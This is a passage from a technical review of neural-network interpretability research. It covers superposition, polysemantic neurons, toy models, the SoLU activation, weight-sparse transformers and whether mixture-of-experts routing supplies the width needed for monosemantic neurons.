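Extra width separates many features only once there are no new features left to represent. If there were exactly 20,000 features in this example, 10,000 dimensions would fully separate only about 3,800, and separating them all would take 20,000 dimensions. These figures depend on the assumed decline in importance, and a steeper decline would leave less reason to add rare features. The figures also refer to dimensions rather than neurons. Rotating the hidden layer doesn't change a sum of squares, so even a feature with its own dimension may be spread over many neurons.

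The most important features do not always get their own dimensions. When Scherlis and colleagues put six features into three dimensions in the 2022 toy model, a feature could share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. This did not happen in their own model.

### Computing with shared neurons

The networks discussed so far mostly store features and recover them, but the neurons in a feed-forward layer also compute new features from old ones. For instance, a neuron might combine "the previous word is *social*" with "this word is *security*". If each such computation needed its own neuron, far fewer features could share the layer's neurons than the storage examples suggest.

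Elhage and colleagues tested this by training a small network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. The exact method, $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, uses two neurons per feature, so 100 features would need 200 neurons, but the network had only 40. When features were rare enough, it computed useful approximations for more features than it had neurons. At intermediate levels of sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic. Many other neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others, so their strongest activations would look more monosemantic than their weaker ones.

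*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) examines how far this can go. The test problem is to compute the logical AND of every pair of $m$ features, each of which is either present or absent. A thousand features have 499,500 pairs. The obvious solution uses one monosemantic neuron per pair, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which outputs 1 only if both features are present.

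Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it an offset of −1, so the neuron stays at zero unless at least two features in its subset are present. To check whether features A and B are both present, one averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both. If they are, all these neurons are active. If only A and an unrelated feature C are present, the few neurons whose subsets also contain C give a false signal, but averaging makes it small. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes the same idea as reusing weights for unrelated calculations. The method works only if few features are present at once.

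With this method the number of neurons grows roughly as $m^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the inputs are themselves in superposition. In the monosemantic solution it grows as $m^2$. But the logarithmic factors can be enormous at realistic sizes. In the simplest version of the proof, where each input has its own coordinate, the width grows as $\log^8 m$ divided by the square of the permitted error. For a thousand features, $\log^8 m$ is about five million, ten times the number of pairs. Such a proof doesn't show that so many neurons are necessary, but it also doesn't show that sharing neurons would reduce the number needed in a layer of ordinary size.

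In the other direction, Adler and Shavit prove that for a broad class of problems that includes pairwise ANDs, a network with $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. If the network only has to represent features, without computing anything, the number can grow exponentially with $n$. The proof is essentially a count of the information that the weights must hold. For example, a network that can put a million features into any chosen order must have different weights for each order, and specifying one order takes about 18.5 million bits. At eight bits per weight, that is about 2.3 million weights, or one square matrix with about 1,500 rows.

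They also give a method that comes close to the limit when only a small, fixed number of features is active. Allowing $v$ active features multiplies the resources it needs by a factor on the order of $v\,2^v \log m$, and $v\,2^v$ is already 10,240 for ten features.

These results make it harder to argue that width removes the reason for features to share neurons. Doubling a layer's width doubles the number of features it could compute with one neuron each, but almost quadruples the upper limit on the number it could compute with shared neurons. It is unknown whether training comes anywhere near that limit. Hänni and colleagues prove that all the pairwise ANDs can be read from a sufficiently wide network with random weights, so this kind of sharing doesn't require specially arranged weights. The fact that a combination of features can be read from a layer is therefore poor evidence that the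 model uses it.

Sharing neurons also affects the connections between features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study weights that link features only because their directions overlap. They have come to see these weights as a central difficulty in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one input to explaining its circuits in general. Having one neuron per feature would avoid the problem in that layer, though features in the residual stream could still overlap.

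### Changing the price of a neuron

The part of Elhage and colleagues' argument that best withstands these objections concerns compute. In the examples above, a model has a fixed number of neurons and uses each as fully as it can. Elhage and colleagues ask what would happen if only active neurons used compute. Suppose again that two independent features each occur on 1% of inputs. A shared neuron would be active on 1.99% of inputs, and two dedicated neurons would be active on 1% each, or 2% in total. Sharing would save only 0.5% of the compute, and only on inputs where both features occur and interfere. Splitting every polysemantic neuron would therefore add almost no compute, however many rare features the model had to represent.

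Elhage and colleagues say this picture is probably too optimistic. An MoE model computes every neuron in each expert it selects, including neurons whose activation is zero. It also has to store all its experts. Under Adler and Shavit's limit, which applies to parameters as well as neurons, computing $m'$ features requires at least on the order of $m' \log m'$ parameters, so routing cannot reduce storage below that level. In the toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues, dense networks had more superposition and lower loss than MoE networks with the same total number of parameters.

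Routing also changes how often features occur together within an expert. Suppose an expert handles one token in 16, including every token that has either of our two features. Each feature is present on 1% of all tokens, so it is present on 16% of that expert's tokens. If the features occur independently within the expert, they occur together on about 9% of the tokens that have either one, compared with 0.5% if they occurred independently across the whole text. Sharing a neuron then causes more interference, which increases the pressure to keep features separate in an expert that specialises in one subject.

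Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, use the same theory of interference to predict a different kind of expert. An MoE layer typically has between 8 and 128 experts, far fewer than the number of specific topics and constructions in ordinary text, so each expert has to handle several. They argue that training should favour grouping unrelated topics in the same expert, such as German grammar and organic chemistry, because their features seldom occur on the same token and can share neurons with little interference. If they are right, routing would preserve much of the incentive for superposition inside each expert.

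## Whether training separates features when it has the room

A wide layer can give each feature its own neuron, but training may not produce that arrangement. The arrangement with the lowest loss may be hard to reach, or several arrangements may have the same loss. The evidence comes mostly from models without routing, where researchers can change the width, the activation function or the weights and see what happens to the neurons.

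### Equal loss, different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, built a small network whose width they could vary freely. In the 2022 toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the hidden layer was itself the bottleneck. Jermyn and colleagues put the bottleneck before the network instead. Their data have 512 features, each present on one input in 64 at a random strength between 0 and 1, so about eight are active at once. A fixed random matrix $P$ compresses the feature vector $f$ to 64 numbers, and the network has to recover the original:

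$$x = Pf, \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b), \qquad y = W_{\text{out}}\,h$$

Training minimises the squared error between $y$ and $f$. Because the researchers chose the features, they could measure directly what each neuron responds to. They presented each feature alone at full strength, then divided each neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations over all 512 features. A neuron that responds equally to two features and to no others scores 0.5. They called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

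With 1,024 neurons, networks that differed only in learning rate (the size of each training step) reached the same loss with very different neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. All these networks had enough neurons to give each feature its own, but the loss did not favor the monosemantic solution.

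The two kinds of neuron differed in their offsets, the components of $b$. Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative offsets and polysemantic neurons had positive ones. As in the pentagon example, a negative offset removes weak false readings. If $P$ gives each feature a random direction of length 1, eight active features produce a false reading of typical size

$$\sqrt{\frac{8 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{64}} \approx 0.20$$

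where $\tfrac{1}{3}$ is the average squared strength of an active feature. In one trained network, the monosemantic neurons started to respond at a feature strength of about 0.4, or twice this value. When features were four times rarer, which halves the typical interference, they started at about 0.3.

Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training. They started the offsets near −1, so low that no neuron was active and the network could not learn. They then let the offsets decay slowly towards zero until neurons began to respond, and turned off the decay for the second half of training. At every learning rate they tried, the networks became highly monosemantic, with a loss comparable to before. A penalty on activations, the more usual method, gave similar results at its best setting.

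About 65 neurons remained polysemantic, one more than the number of compressed inputs. Together they raised each output slightly in proportion to the feature's apparent strength, which improved the estimates a little. The method was also fragile. On a second task, which required outputting absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss, but producing them now took a slower decay or a higher learning rate as well as a negative starting offset.

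Adding neurons lowered the loss up to 512 neurons, one per feature. Beyond that, the loss barely improved, but the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising. Starting with negative offsets made the loss slightly worse in networks with 256 to 512 neurons and slightly better in wider ones. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that polysemanticity results from having too few neurons. Yang and colleagues later varied width in models trained on chess games, a less artificial setting.

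Width did not help when too many features were active at once. With 1,024 neurons, twice as many as there were features, almost no monosemantic neurons remained once a typical input had about 128 active features. The 64 compressed inputs no longer held enough information to tell the features apart, and adding neurons after the bottleneck cannot restore that information. A feed-forward layer could face the same problem if the residual stream it reads from carries too many active features.

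Each extra neuron also adds 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so computation grows in proportion to the layer's width. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce this computation by removing connections at random before training, but even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that an ordinary dense network did better with the same computation. They concluded that a wide layer would need another way to reduce the computation per neuron.

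### Sharing by accident

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) describes how features can share a neuron even when there are neurons to spare. A network starts with random weights, so each feature is by chance slightly better aligned with one neuron than with the others. Training can strengthen that alignment until the neuron represents the feature. If two features start out best aligned with the same neuron, it may come to represent both.

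The expected number of such collisions is easy to estimate. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, any given pair starts on the same neuron with probability $1/m$, so there are about $n^2/2m$ colliding pairs. In half of them the two features have opposite signs. A ReLU at the output can then separate them, as it did for two features in one dimension, and training has no reason to move either. That leaves about

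$$\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

shared neurons. Simulations with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed well with this estimate.

For 10,000 features and 20,000 neurons, the formula gives 1,250 shared neurons, which would affect a quarter of the features. With 100,000 neurons it gives 250, which would affect 5% of the features. The layer would need 25 million neurons to bring the expected number down to one. Width therefore reduces accidental sharing, but a layer with somewhat more neurons than features would still have a lot of it.

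These figures probably overstate the problem for a language model. In the simulations, no two features were ever present together, so features that shared a hidden unit never interfered with each other, and nothing in training favored separating them. The hidden units could also take large negative values, which ReLU neurons cannot. The networks of Jermyn and colleagues had ReLU neurons and about eight features present at a time, which may help explain why nearly every feature could get its own neuron.

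Lecomte and colleagues name regularization and random noise in the neurons as two causes of accidental sharing. In the simulations, the regularization was an activation penalty that concentrated each feature on one neuron. The same kind of penalty can therefore make neurons cleaner or preserve accidental sharing, depending on whether sharing a neuron hurts the network's performance.

Polysemantic neurons in a wide layer therefore don't prove that the layer is still too narrow. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a researcher would have to recover more features than dimensions from the layer's activations to show that.

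### What cross-entropy rewards

The experiments of Jermyn and colleagues all used squared error, whereas language models train on *cross-entropy*. For each token, this loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, measured in nats. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, and $\ln 1000 \approx 6.91$ nats if it was one in 1,000.

Bricken and colleagues say this difference is why their attempt to get monosemantic neurons from sparse activations failed. In the extreme case, they let only one neuron be active at a time, which rules out superposition because features can no longer share a combination of active neurons. Individual neurons were still polysemantic.

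Their explanation uses a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The data have four equally common features, of which exactly one is present at a time, and each determines a different next token. If the neuron responds only to feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$ nats. If the neuron is polysemantic and responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but the average loss is lower, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats.

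The gap is much larger with a realistic number of possible tokens. Suppose two equally common features, A and B, each determine the next token among 1,000, and the model spreads its prediction evenly over all 1,000 when the neuron is off. (The neuron must also be off on many other inputs, or the model could learn that "off" means B.) On the inputs where A or B is present, the average losses are

$$\text{A only: } \frac{0 + \ln 1000}{2} \approx 3.45, \qquad \text{both: } \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

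Cross-entropy punishes a feature that the model ignores much more than it punishes uncertainty between two possibilities.

Under squared error, a neuron shared by A and B has no such advantage. Suppose the target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, and the model outputs zeros when the neuron is off. A neuron for A alone gives an error of 0 on A and 1 on B, which averages 0.5. The shared neuron outputs 0.5 for each token, so its error is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$ on both A and B. If A is twice as common as B, the neuron for A alone has the lower squared error, at 0.33 against 0.44, but the shared neuron still has the lower cross-entropy, at 0.64 against 2.30. Results from networks trained on squared error therefore may not hold for language models.

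More generally, cross-entropy rewards a neuron for the information it carries. With $n$ equally common features, one present at a time, and a neuron that is on for a fraction $q$ of them, the loss is

$$L = \ln n + q\ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

This is lowest at $q = 0.5$, when the neuron responds to half the features. Such a neuron reduces the loss by 0.69 nats per token, whereas one that is on for 1% of inputs reduces it by only 0.056. When neurons are scarce, it is therefore inefficient to use one for a single rare feature.

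Extra width removes this pressure if there are enough neurons for every useful feature. With 1,000 features, 1,000 neurons and one neuron active at a time, giving each feature its own neuron brings the loss to zero, and sharing could only raise it. With 900 neurons, the loss is lowest, at 0.14 nats, when 100 neurons each represent two features and the other 800 represent one each. Giving 899 features their own neurons and putting the remaining 101 on the last neuron would give a loss of 0.47 nats.

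However, language models probably have a long tail of rare features, and letting a rare feature without its own neuron share one can reduce the loss. Suppose a neuron already serves feature B, and feature C is 100 times rarer. Leaving C out adds 0.069 nats of loss per occurrence of B, while letting C share the neuron adds 0.056, including the uncertainty this adds to the predictions for B. Under these assumptions, sharing gives the lower loss until C is about 370 times rarer than B. When C is 100 times rarer, the shared neuron would not be strictly monosemantic, but 99% of its activations would come from B, so it would still be much easier to interpret than a neuron that responded equally often to both.

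The single-neuron example also leaves out that real neurons have graded activations, that later layers can use context to tell A from B, and that a token usually has many features at once. The last point especially limits the experiments with one active neuron. If ten properties can each be present or absent, a layer with one active neuron needs 1,024 neurons to represent every combination, but a layer with several active neurons needs only ten, one per property. The objection of Bricken and colleagues is thus strong evidence that sparse activation alone does not produce clean neurons, and weaker evidence about very wide layers with a moderate number of active neurons.

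### An activation function that favours single neurons

Before those experiments, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make language models more readable by changing only the activation function. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each input $z_i$ by its share in a softmax over the whole layer:

$$\text{SoLU}(z)_i = z_i\,\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Large inputs therefore suppress small ones. For a layer of four neurons, an input of (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). A feature on one neuron keeps most of its strength, since (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but a feature spread evenly as (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Training should then favor concentrating features on single neurons.

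On its own, SoLU made neurons seem much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the performance by adding a LayerNorm after the activation function. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. With this change, models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

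To test interpretability, some of the authors rated neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. At each of five model sizes, they compared 60 neurons from the SoLU model with 60 from an ordinary one. For models of up to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons passed, compared with about 35% of ordinary neurons.

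At 64 layers the figures were 42% and 33%. With 60 neurons in each group, the nine-point gap is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The largest model's neurons may have represented more sophisticated concepts that take longer to recognise, or SoLU may have stopped helping. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two, so part of the gain came from the normalisation.

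The LayerNorm also weakens the interpretation of these results. Take a layer of eight neurons and two inputs of equal length, one with a 4 on a single neuron and the other with a 2 on each of four neurons. SoLU reduces the first to a vector of length 3.5 and the second to one of length 0.9. After LayerNorm, both have length 2.8. A feature spread over several neurons is therefore weak in the activations that researchers inspect, but later layers receive it at full strength. LayerNorm cancels the softmax's denominator, so a model that used $z_i e^{z_i}$, with no competition between neurons, would produce the same outputs.

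Elhage and colleagues suspected that the LayerNorm let superposition persist in small activations. They looked at a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts, and one author sorted about a thousand examples taken from before and after the LayerNorm. Many more of the weak activations came from unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it. The difference was large, but the comparison was informal and the author knew which group each example came from.

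The raters could not have noticed this, because they saw only text that activated the neuron strongly. In a note added later, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about the measure, particularly when an architecture favours clean strong activations. They still found many neurons that they had not understood in ordinary models, including three that respond to "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. SoLU probably made one part of the model's computation easier to see while hiding another part. Performance recovered once features could spread out again, which also suggests that the models benefited from superposition.

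### Removing most of the weights

Gao and colleagues limited the connections between neurons instead. If a neuron can read from and write to only a few places, spreading one feature over many neurons uses up scarce connections. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They allowed all the weights to be nonzero at first, then gradually reduced the number. The network could therefore learn which connections to keep, unlike the networks of Jermyn and colleagues, whose missing connections were random and fixed.

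To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double closing quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit* that could do it, meaning a set of nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, joined by non-zero weights. To check that the circuit was sufficient, they fixed every other node at its average activation. To check that it was necessary, they disabled only the circuit, which severely damaged performance. At equal loss on ordinary text, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models.

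The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects an opening quote and another distinguishes double from single quotes. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing quote. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the whole model, so someone might have found it without knowing the task in advance.

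In another circuit, the model estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake is better evidence that they understood the circuit than a plausible description of a neuron would be. But they analyzed three circuits by hand, chosen partly because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

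Width helped in these models too. When Gao and colleagues made a model larger but kept the number of non-zero weights fixed, each neuron had fewer connections on average, and both the model's predictions and its interpretability improved. Making the weights sparser at a fixed total size gave smaller circuits but worse performance. This result bears more directly on the argument for wide layers than the toy experiments do, because the models were trained on real text with cross-entropy. However, they measured interpretability by circuit size, and a small circuit can still contain polysemantic neurons.

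In the quote circuit, only some nodes had a single meaning across the whole training distribution, and in circuits for harder tasks, many concepts were still spread over nodes that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be advantageous, or that their models were too narrow, with thousands of hidden units where SAEs can have millions. The first explanation would fit the cross-entropy objection, but their experiments do not distinguish between the two.

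The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether single weights can also be explained. It examines one of the sparse coding models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and an ordinary Pythia model with 70 million parameters. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models appear to have individual explanations, far more than in dense models. The share among non-zero weights is the informative figure because the paper also counts zeros as trivially interpretable, which alone would make almost every weight interpretable in a model where 999 weights in 1,000 are zero.

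The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. GPUs are built for dense matrices, and scattered zeros do little to speed them up. Many neurons in the sparse models also stopped activating during training. Gao and colleagues have struggled to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability, and they do not expect the method to produce frontier models.

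They have also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They train the sparse model together with *bridges*, small networks that translate activations between the two models at every layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test on the colon after "while True" had a weaker effect.

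Gao and colleagues also propose combining sparse weights with MoE routing, though they did not test this. They found that sparse weights let more neurons be active at once before features became polysemantic. By analogy, they suggest that running only a few experts per token could let a model have more non-zero weights before its computations overlap, since each token would use only some of those weights.

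## A routed layer as a wide, sparse layer

The last premise in the argument for wide layers is that routing supplies the necessary width and sparsity with a manageable amount of computation. An MoE layer computes a sum, and regrouping its terms gives a single feed-forward layer with as many neurons as all the experts together. Yang and colleagues use this regrouping to argue that experts are a natural way to build a readable model. Liu, Dettmers and colleagues had already used a similar one to compare efficient architectures in *Towards A Unified View of Sparse Feed-Forward Network* (2023). The algebra is correct, but the resulting layer is not quite the wide layer that the argument calls for.

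### Regrouping the experts

Let $h^{(i)}$ be the hidden vector of expert $i$ and $W^{(i)}$ its output matrix, so that $E_i(x) = W^{(i)}h^{(i)}$. Set the gate weight $g_i$ to zero for every expert that the router leaves out. Since $g_i$ is a single number, it can multiply either the expert's output or its hidden vector:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,W^{(i)}h^{(i)} = \begin{bmatrix} W^{(1)} & \cdots & W^{(N)} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} g_1 h^{(1)} \\ \vdots \\ g_N h^{(N)} \end{bmatrix} = W_{\text{all}}\,z$$

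$W_{\text{all}}$ consists of the experts' output matrices placed side by side, and $z$ consists of their scaled hidden vectors stacked together. The combined layer is exactly equivalent to the routed layer. If each of the $N$ experts has $D$ neurons, the combined layer has $ND$ neurons.

In their chess models, Yang and colleagues used eight experts of 2,048 neurons each and ran two per token. The vector $z$ has 16,384 components. The router sets 12,288 of them to zero, so 4,096 can be nonzero, the same number as in the dense model they compared it with. The residual stream had 512 components, so two experts need about 4.2 million multiplications per token. A standard router adds only 4,096. The routed layer is therefore four times as wide as the dense one for almost the same computation, though it also has four times as many weights to store.

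The input side is less ordinary. A neuron with input weights $w$ in expert $i$ contributes

$$z_j = g_i(x)\,\sigma(w \cdot x)$$

In a dense layer, a neuron's activation depends on the input and the neuron's own weights. In a routed layer, it also depends on the router's scores for the neuron's expert and for the competing experts. Routing can therefore make a neuron look monosemantic in $z$ even when its weights alone would have made it polysemantic. For example, if a neuron's weights respond equally to German text and organic chemistry, but the router sends German to that neuron's expert and chemistry elsewhere, the neuron will be at zero on chemistry.

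Researchers therefore have to specify which activation they are interpreting. Yang and colleagues interpret the scaled vector $z$, which already includes the router's decision. Someone who ran the same expert on every token and interpreted $h^{(i)}$ instead could reach a different conclusion about the same neuron.

### Sparsity in blocks

The zeros in $z$ come in blocks of 2,048, one for each expert the router doesn't choose. Because the router chooses two experts from eight, it can produce only 28 patterns of live neurons. If a layer could choose any 4,096 of its 16,384 neurons, the number of possible patterns would have about 4,000 digits. Yang and colleagues therefore call $z$ "structured sparse".

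Switching whole blocks on and off provides only a small part of the sparsity that a rare feature needs. Suppose a feature is present on one token in 1,000 and has its own neuron, which should be silent on the other 999. If the experts share the tokens evenly, each runs on 250 of them, so the router silences the neuron on 750. The neuron's own weights and activation function have to keep it silent on the remaining 249, as they would in a dense layer.

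In standard experts with GELU activations, Yang and colleagues counted about 4,091 non-zero neurons per token out of the 4,096 available (experts with ReLU had far fewer). This count somewhat overstates how dense the activations were, since many of the values were close to zero. But nearly all of the layer's sparsity came from the router.

The gate also rescales all of an expert's neurons by the same weight. With two experts running, equal scores give each a weight of 0.5. If the first expert's score is higher by 2, its weight is 0.88. A neuron in the first expert can therefore become 76% stronger in $z$ when the second expert's score falls by 2, even if the neuron's input $w \cdot x$ stays the same. Whether that neuron passes a fixed threshold for being active therefore depends partly on which other expert was chosen.

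The regrouping also adds no room on the output side. The 16,384 columns of $W_{\text{all}}$ all lie in a 512-dimensional space, which makes 32 columns per dimension. Even the 4,096 neurons that can be active on one token outnumber the output dimensions eight to one. A feature can therefore have its own neuron and still share its output direction with others, unless the designer gives experts separate output coordinates.

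### Block size as a design choice

The algebra does not require blocks of thousands of neurons. Liu and colleagues define the block size $g$ as the number of neurons that share one selection weight. A conventional expert has $g = 4d$, as wide as an ordinary feed-forward layer. At $g = 1$, the layer selects neurons individually. Liu and colleagues regard the conventional size mainly as a leftover from how people first derived these methods.

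To test other sizes, they took a 24-layer transformer with 1,024 stream components and made four of its feed-forward layers 16 times as wide, giving each 65,536 neurons, of which 4,096 ran on each token. They trained every model on 60 billion tokens and measured perplexity on text from other sources. The dense model's perplexity was 16.96. With blocks assigned at random, perplexity was 15.75 for blocks of 4,096 neurons and 15.35 for blocks of one neuron. When they chose the blocks with the highest average activation, the same reduction in block size lowered perplexity from 15.56 to 14.69.

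Their explanation is the number of available combinations. Choosing one block of 4,096 neurons out of 16 allows 16 patterns. Choosing two blocks of 2,048 out of 32 allows 496, and four blocks of 1,024 out of 64 allows 635,376. With half-sized blocks, half of one expert's neurons can run alongside half of another's, which full-sized blocks don't allow. They ran each configuration only once, after finding in preliminary tests of their baselines that the random seed made almost no difference.

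Random assignment still gave most of the benefit, lowering perplexity at $g=1$ by 1.61 relative to the dense model, compared with 2.27 for selection by the neurons' own activations. Extra width can therefore improve prediction substantially even if the choice of neurons has little to do with the content of the text, so a low loss is not evidence that the blocks are meaningful.

The selection method mattered more for small blocks. A standard router scores blocks with its own matrix, without using the neurons' input weights. Liu and colleagues replaced each row of that matrix with the average input vector of the block's neurons. With blocks of 4,096 neurons, this gave a perplexity of 16.44, about the same as a Switch-style router's 16.45. With blocks of 64, it gave 14.80. The average of 4,096 neurons is a poor guide to any one of them. A neuron that responds to a rare feature may be in a block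 whose score mostly reflects other features, so the router can switch the neuron off even when its feature is present, which makes the neuron harder to interpret.

Smaller blocks add overhead. A learned router's share of the model's computation would rise from 0.015% with blocks of 4,096 to 0.94% with blocks of 64 and 38% with blocks of one. Choosing blocks by their actual activations avoids the router but requires computing every neuron's activation first, which increased training computation by 57%. In the usual multi-GPU set-up, communication also grows with the number of blocks. Liu and colleagues consider blocks of one too extreme to be practical and expect the best size to be somewhere in between. They measured prediction and computation, so their results don't show whether smaller blocks give neurons cleaner meanings.

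### The toy model with experts

Chaudhari and colleagues studied superposition directly by adding experts to the 2022 toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Each expert $e$ is a small version of that model with its own matrix $W^e$ and offset, and it estimates the full feature vector $x$ from its hidden vector $h^e = W^e x$. A router scores the experts from $x$ and combines the outputs of the top $k$. There is no load-balancing loss. With $k=1$, multiplying $x$ by a positive number scales every score equally, so the top expert stays the same. A feature present alone therefore always goes to the same expert, whatever its strength, and Chaudhari and colleagues say that the expert *occupies* this feature.

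They use two measures. *Feature dimensionality* is the share of a dimension that feature $i$ has within expert $e$:

$$D_i^e = \frac{\lVert W_i^e\rVert^2}{\sum_j \big(\hat W_i^e \cdot W_j^e\big)^2}$$

where $W_i^e$ is the feature's direction and $\hat W_i^e$ is the same direction at length 1. This is the capacity of Scherlis and colleagues, applied inside one expert, so it is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself.

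The other measure, *features per dimension*, is $\lVert W\rVert_F^2/m$ for a dense network with $m$ hidden dimensions. The numerator is the sum of all squared weights. If represented features have directions of length 1 and ignored features have length 0, it simply counts the represented features. For an MoE network, Chaudhari and colleagues weight each expert by its use, $p_e$, and divide by the number of experts that run:

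$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_e p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m}$$

Their main comparison has 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions, either in one dense network or divided among experts.

| Network | Dimensions per expert | Experts used | Live dimensions | Possible selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | – | 20 | 1 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 45 |
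| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 | 15,504 |

The MoE networks had fewer features per dimension than the dense one. Averaged over five runs, the dense network had a lower reconstruction loss than the MoE networks at every level of feature rarity. The difference in loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 and narrowed as the number of experts increased.

Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the drop in superposition to routing sparsity, but the sparsity ratio is 0.25, 0.20 and 0.25 in the three MoE networks, so it can't explain the differences between them. The number of possible expert selections changes much more. The narrowing gap looks like the block-size effect that Liu and colleagues found, with similar numbers of active units in finer combinations. The router is another possible cause. The matched parameter count leaves it out, but for 20 experts it has 2,000 weights, as many as all the expert matrices together.

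### No sharp boundaries

As a feature's rarity and relative importance change, dense toy networks switch abruptly between ignoring it, giving it its own dimension and making it share one. Chaudhari and colleagues varied the same two properties in networks with experts and found that the abrupt switches disappeared, even with only two experts. They suggest that shared and separate dimensions give similar losses in an MoE network, so training does not settle consistently on either.

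Unstable training is another possible explanation. The result for each setting came from the lowest-loss network of ten, yet neighbouring settings still gave noticeably different results. In one small case, three networks with two features, three experts and one hidden dimension per expert differed only in their starting weights. The first sent every input to one expert and had a loss of 0.08. The second used another expert when feature 1 was active and had a loss of 0.04. The third had separate experts for feature 1 alone, feature 2 alone and both together, and had a loss of 0.025. If training often misses the best arrangement by this much, a sharp boundary between the best arrangements could exist without showing up in the experiment.

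The starting weights also determined which expert represented which feature. In networks with 20 features and four experts, Chaudhari and colleagues initialised the router so that each expert started with one chosen feature. After training, each expert represented that feature monosemantically and no other. When they instead gave the five most important features to the first expert, the next five to the second and so on, the first expert represented four of its five features monosemantically, and the other experts represented none of theirs that way. When the features were equally important, they all ended up in superposition, though the features an expert had started with overlapped less than the rest.

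These are weak tests of the case that matters for language, in which features are rare. Each feature was present on 90% of inputs, so about 18 of the 20 were active at once. Dense toy networks also give the most important features their own dimensions when features are this common. The experiment shows that the initial routing influences the division of labour among experts, but it doesn't show that routing separates rare features that would otherwise share dimensions.

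A larger test had 100 features and ten experts with ten dimensions each, enough for every feature to have its own dimension. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks from ordinary random weights, which gave 1,000 experts. Of these, 461 represented no feature monosemantically, 387 represented one and 152 more than one. That is about seven monosemantic features per network, counting a feature once for each expert that represents it this way. Starting the router with assigned features raised the figure to about ten.

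In the same test, an expert with one monosemantic feature received 67% of the inputs that contained only this feature, but just 18% of those that contained it along with others. On the other 82%, the expert's clean representation was unused, and a different expert had to represent the feature or leave it out. Such a unit can therefore have high precision but low recall as a detector of the feature, so a researcher who sees it at zero cannot conclude that the feature is absent.

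### What the lower score means

None of this shows that single hidden units are interpretable. As in the 2022 toy model, $h^e$ has no activation function, so features can be free of interference and still lie at an angle to the hidden-unit axes. This objection doesn't apply to the 20-expert network, because each expert has only one dimension, so a feature with a dimensionality of 1 must be the only feature its hidden unit represents.

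Features per dimension is a rough measure even of superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that Elhage and colleagues proposed it for toy models with equally important features and did not intend it as a general measure. An expert with one hidden dimension scores 1 whether it represents one feature at length 1 or two features at length 0.71. Feature dimensionality distinguishes these cases because it is 1 for the single feature and 0.5 for each of the two.

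The weighting makes the score an average over the experts in use. Suppose the four-expert network sends a quarter of the inputs to each expert. Its score is then

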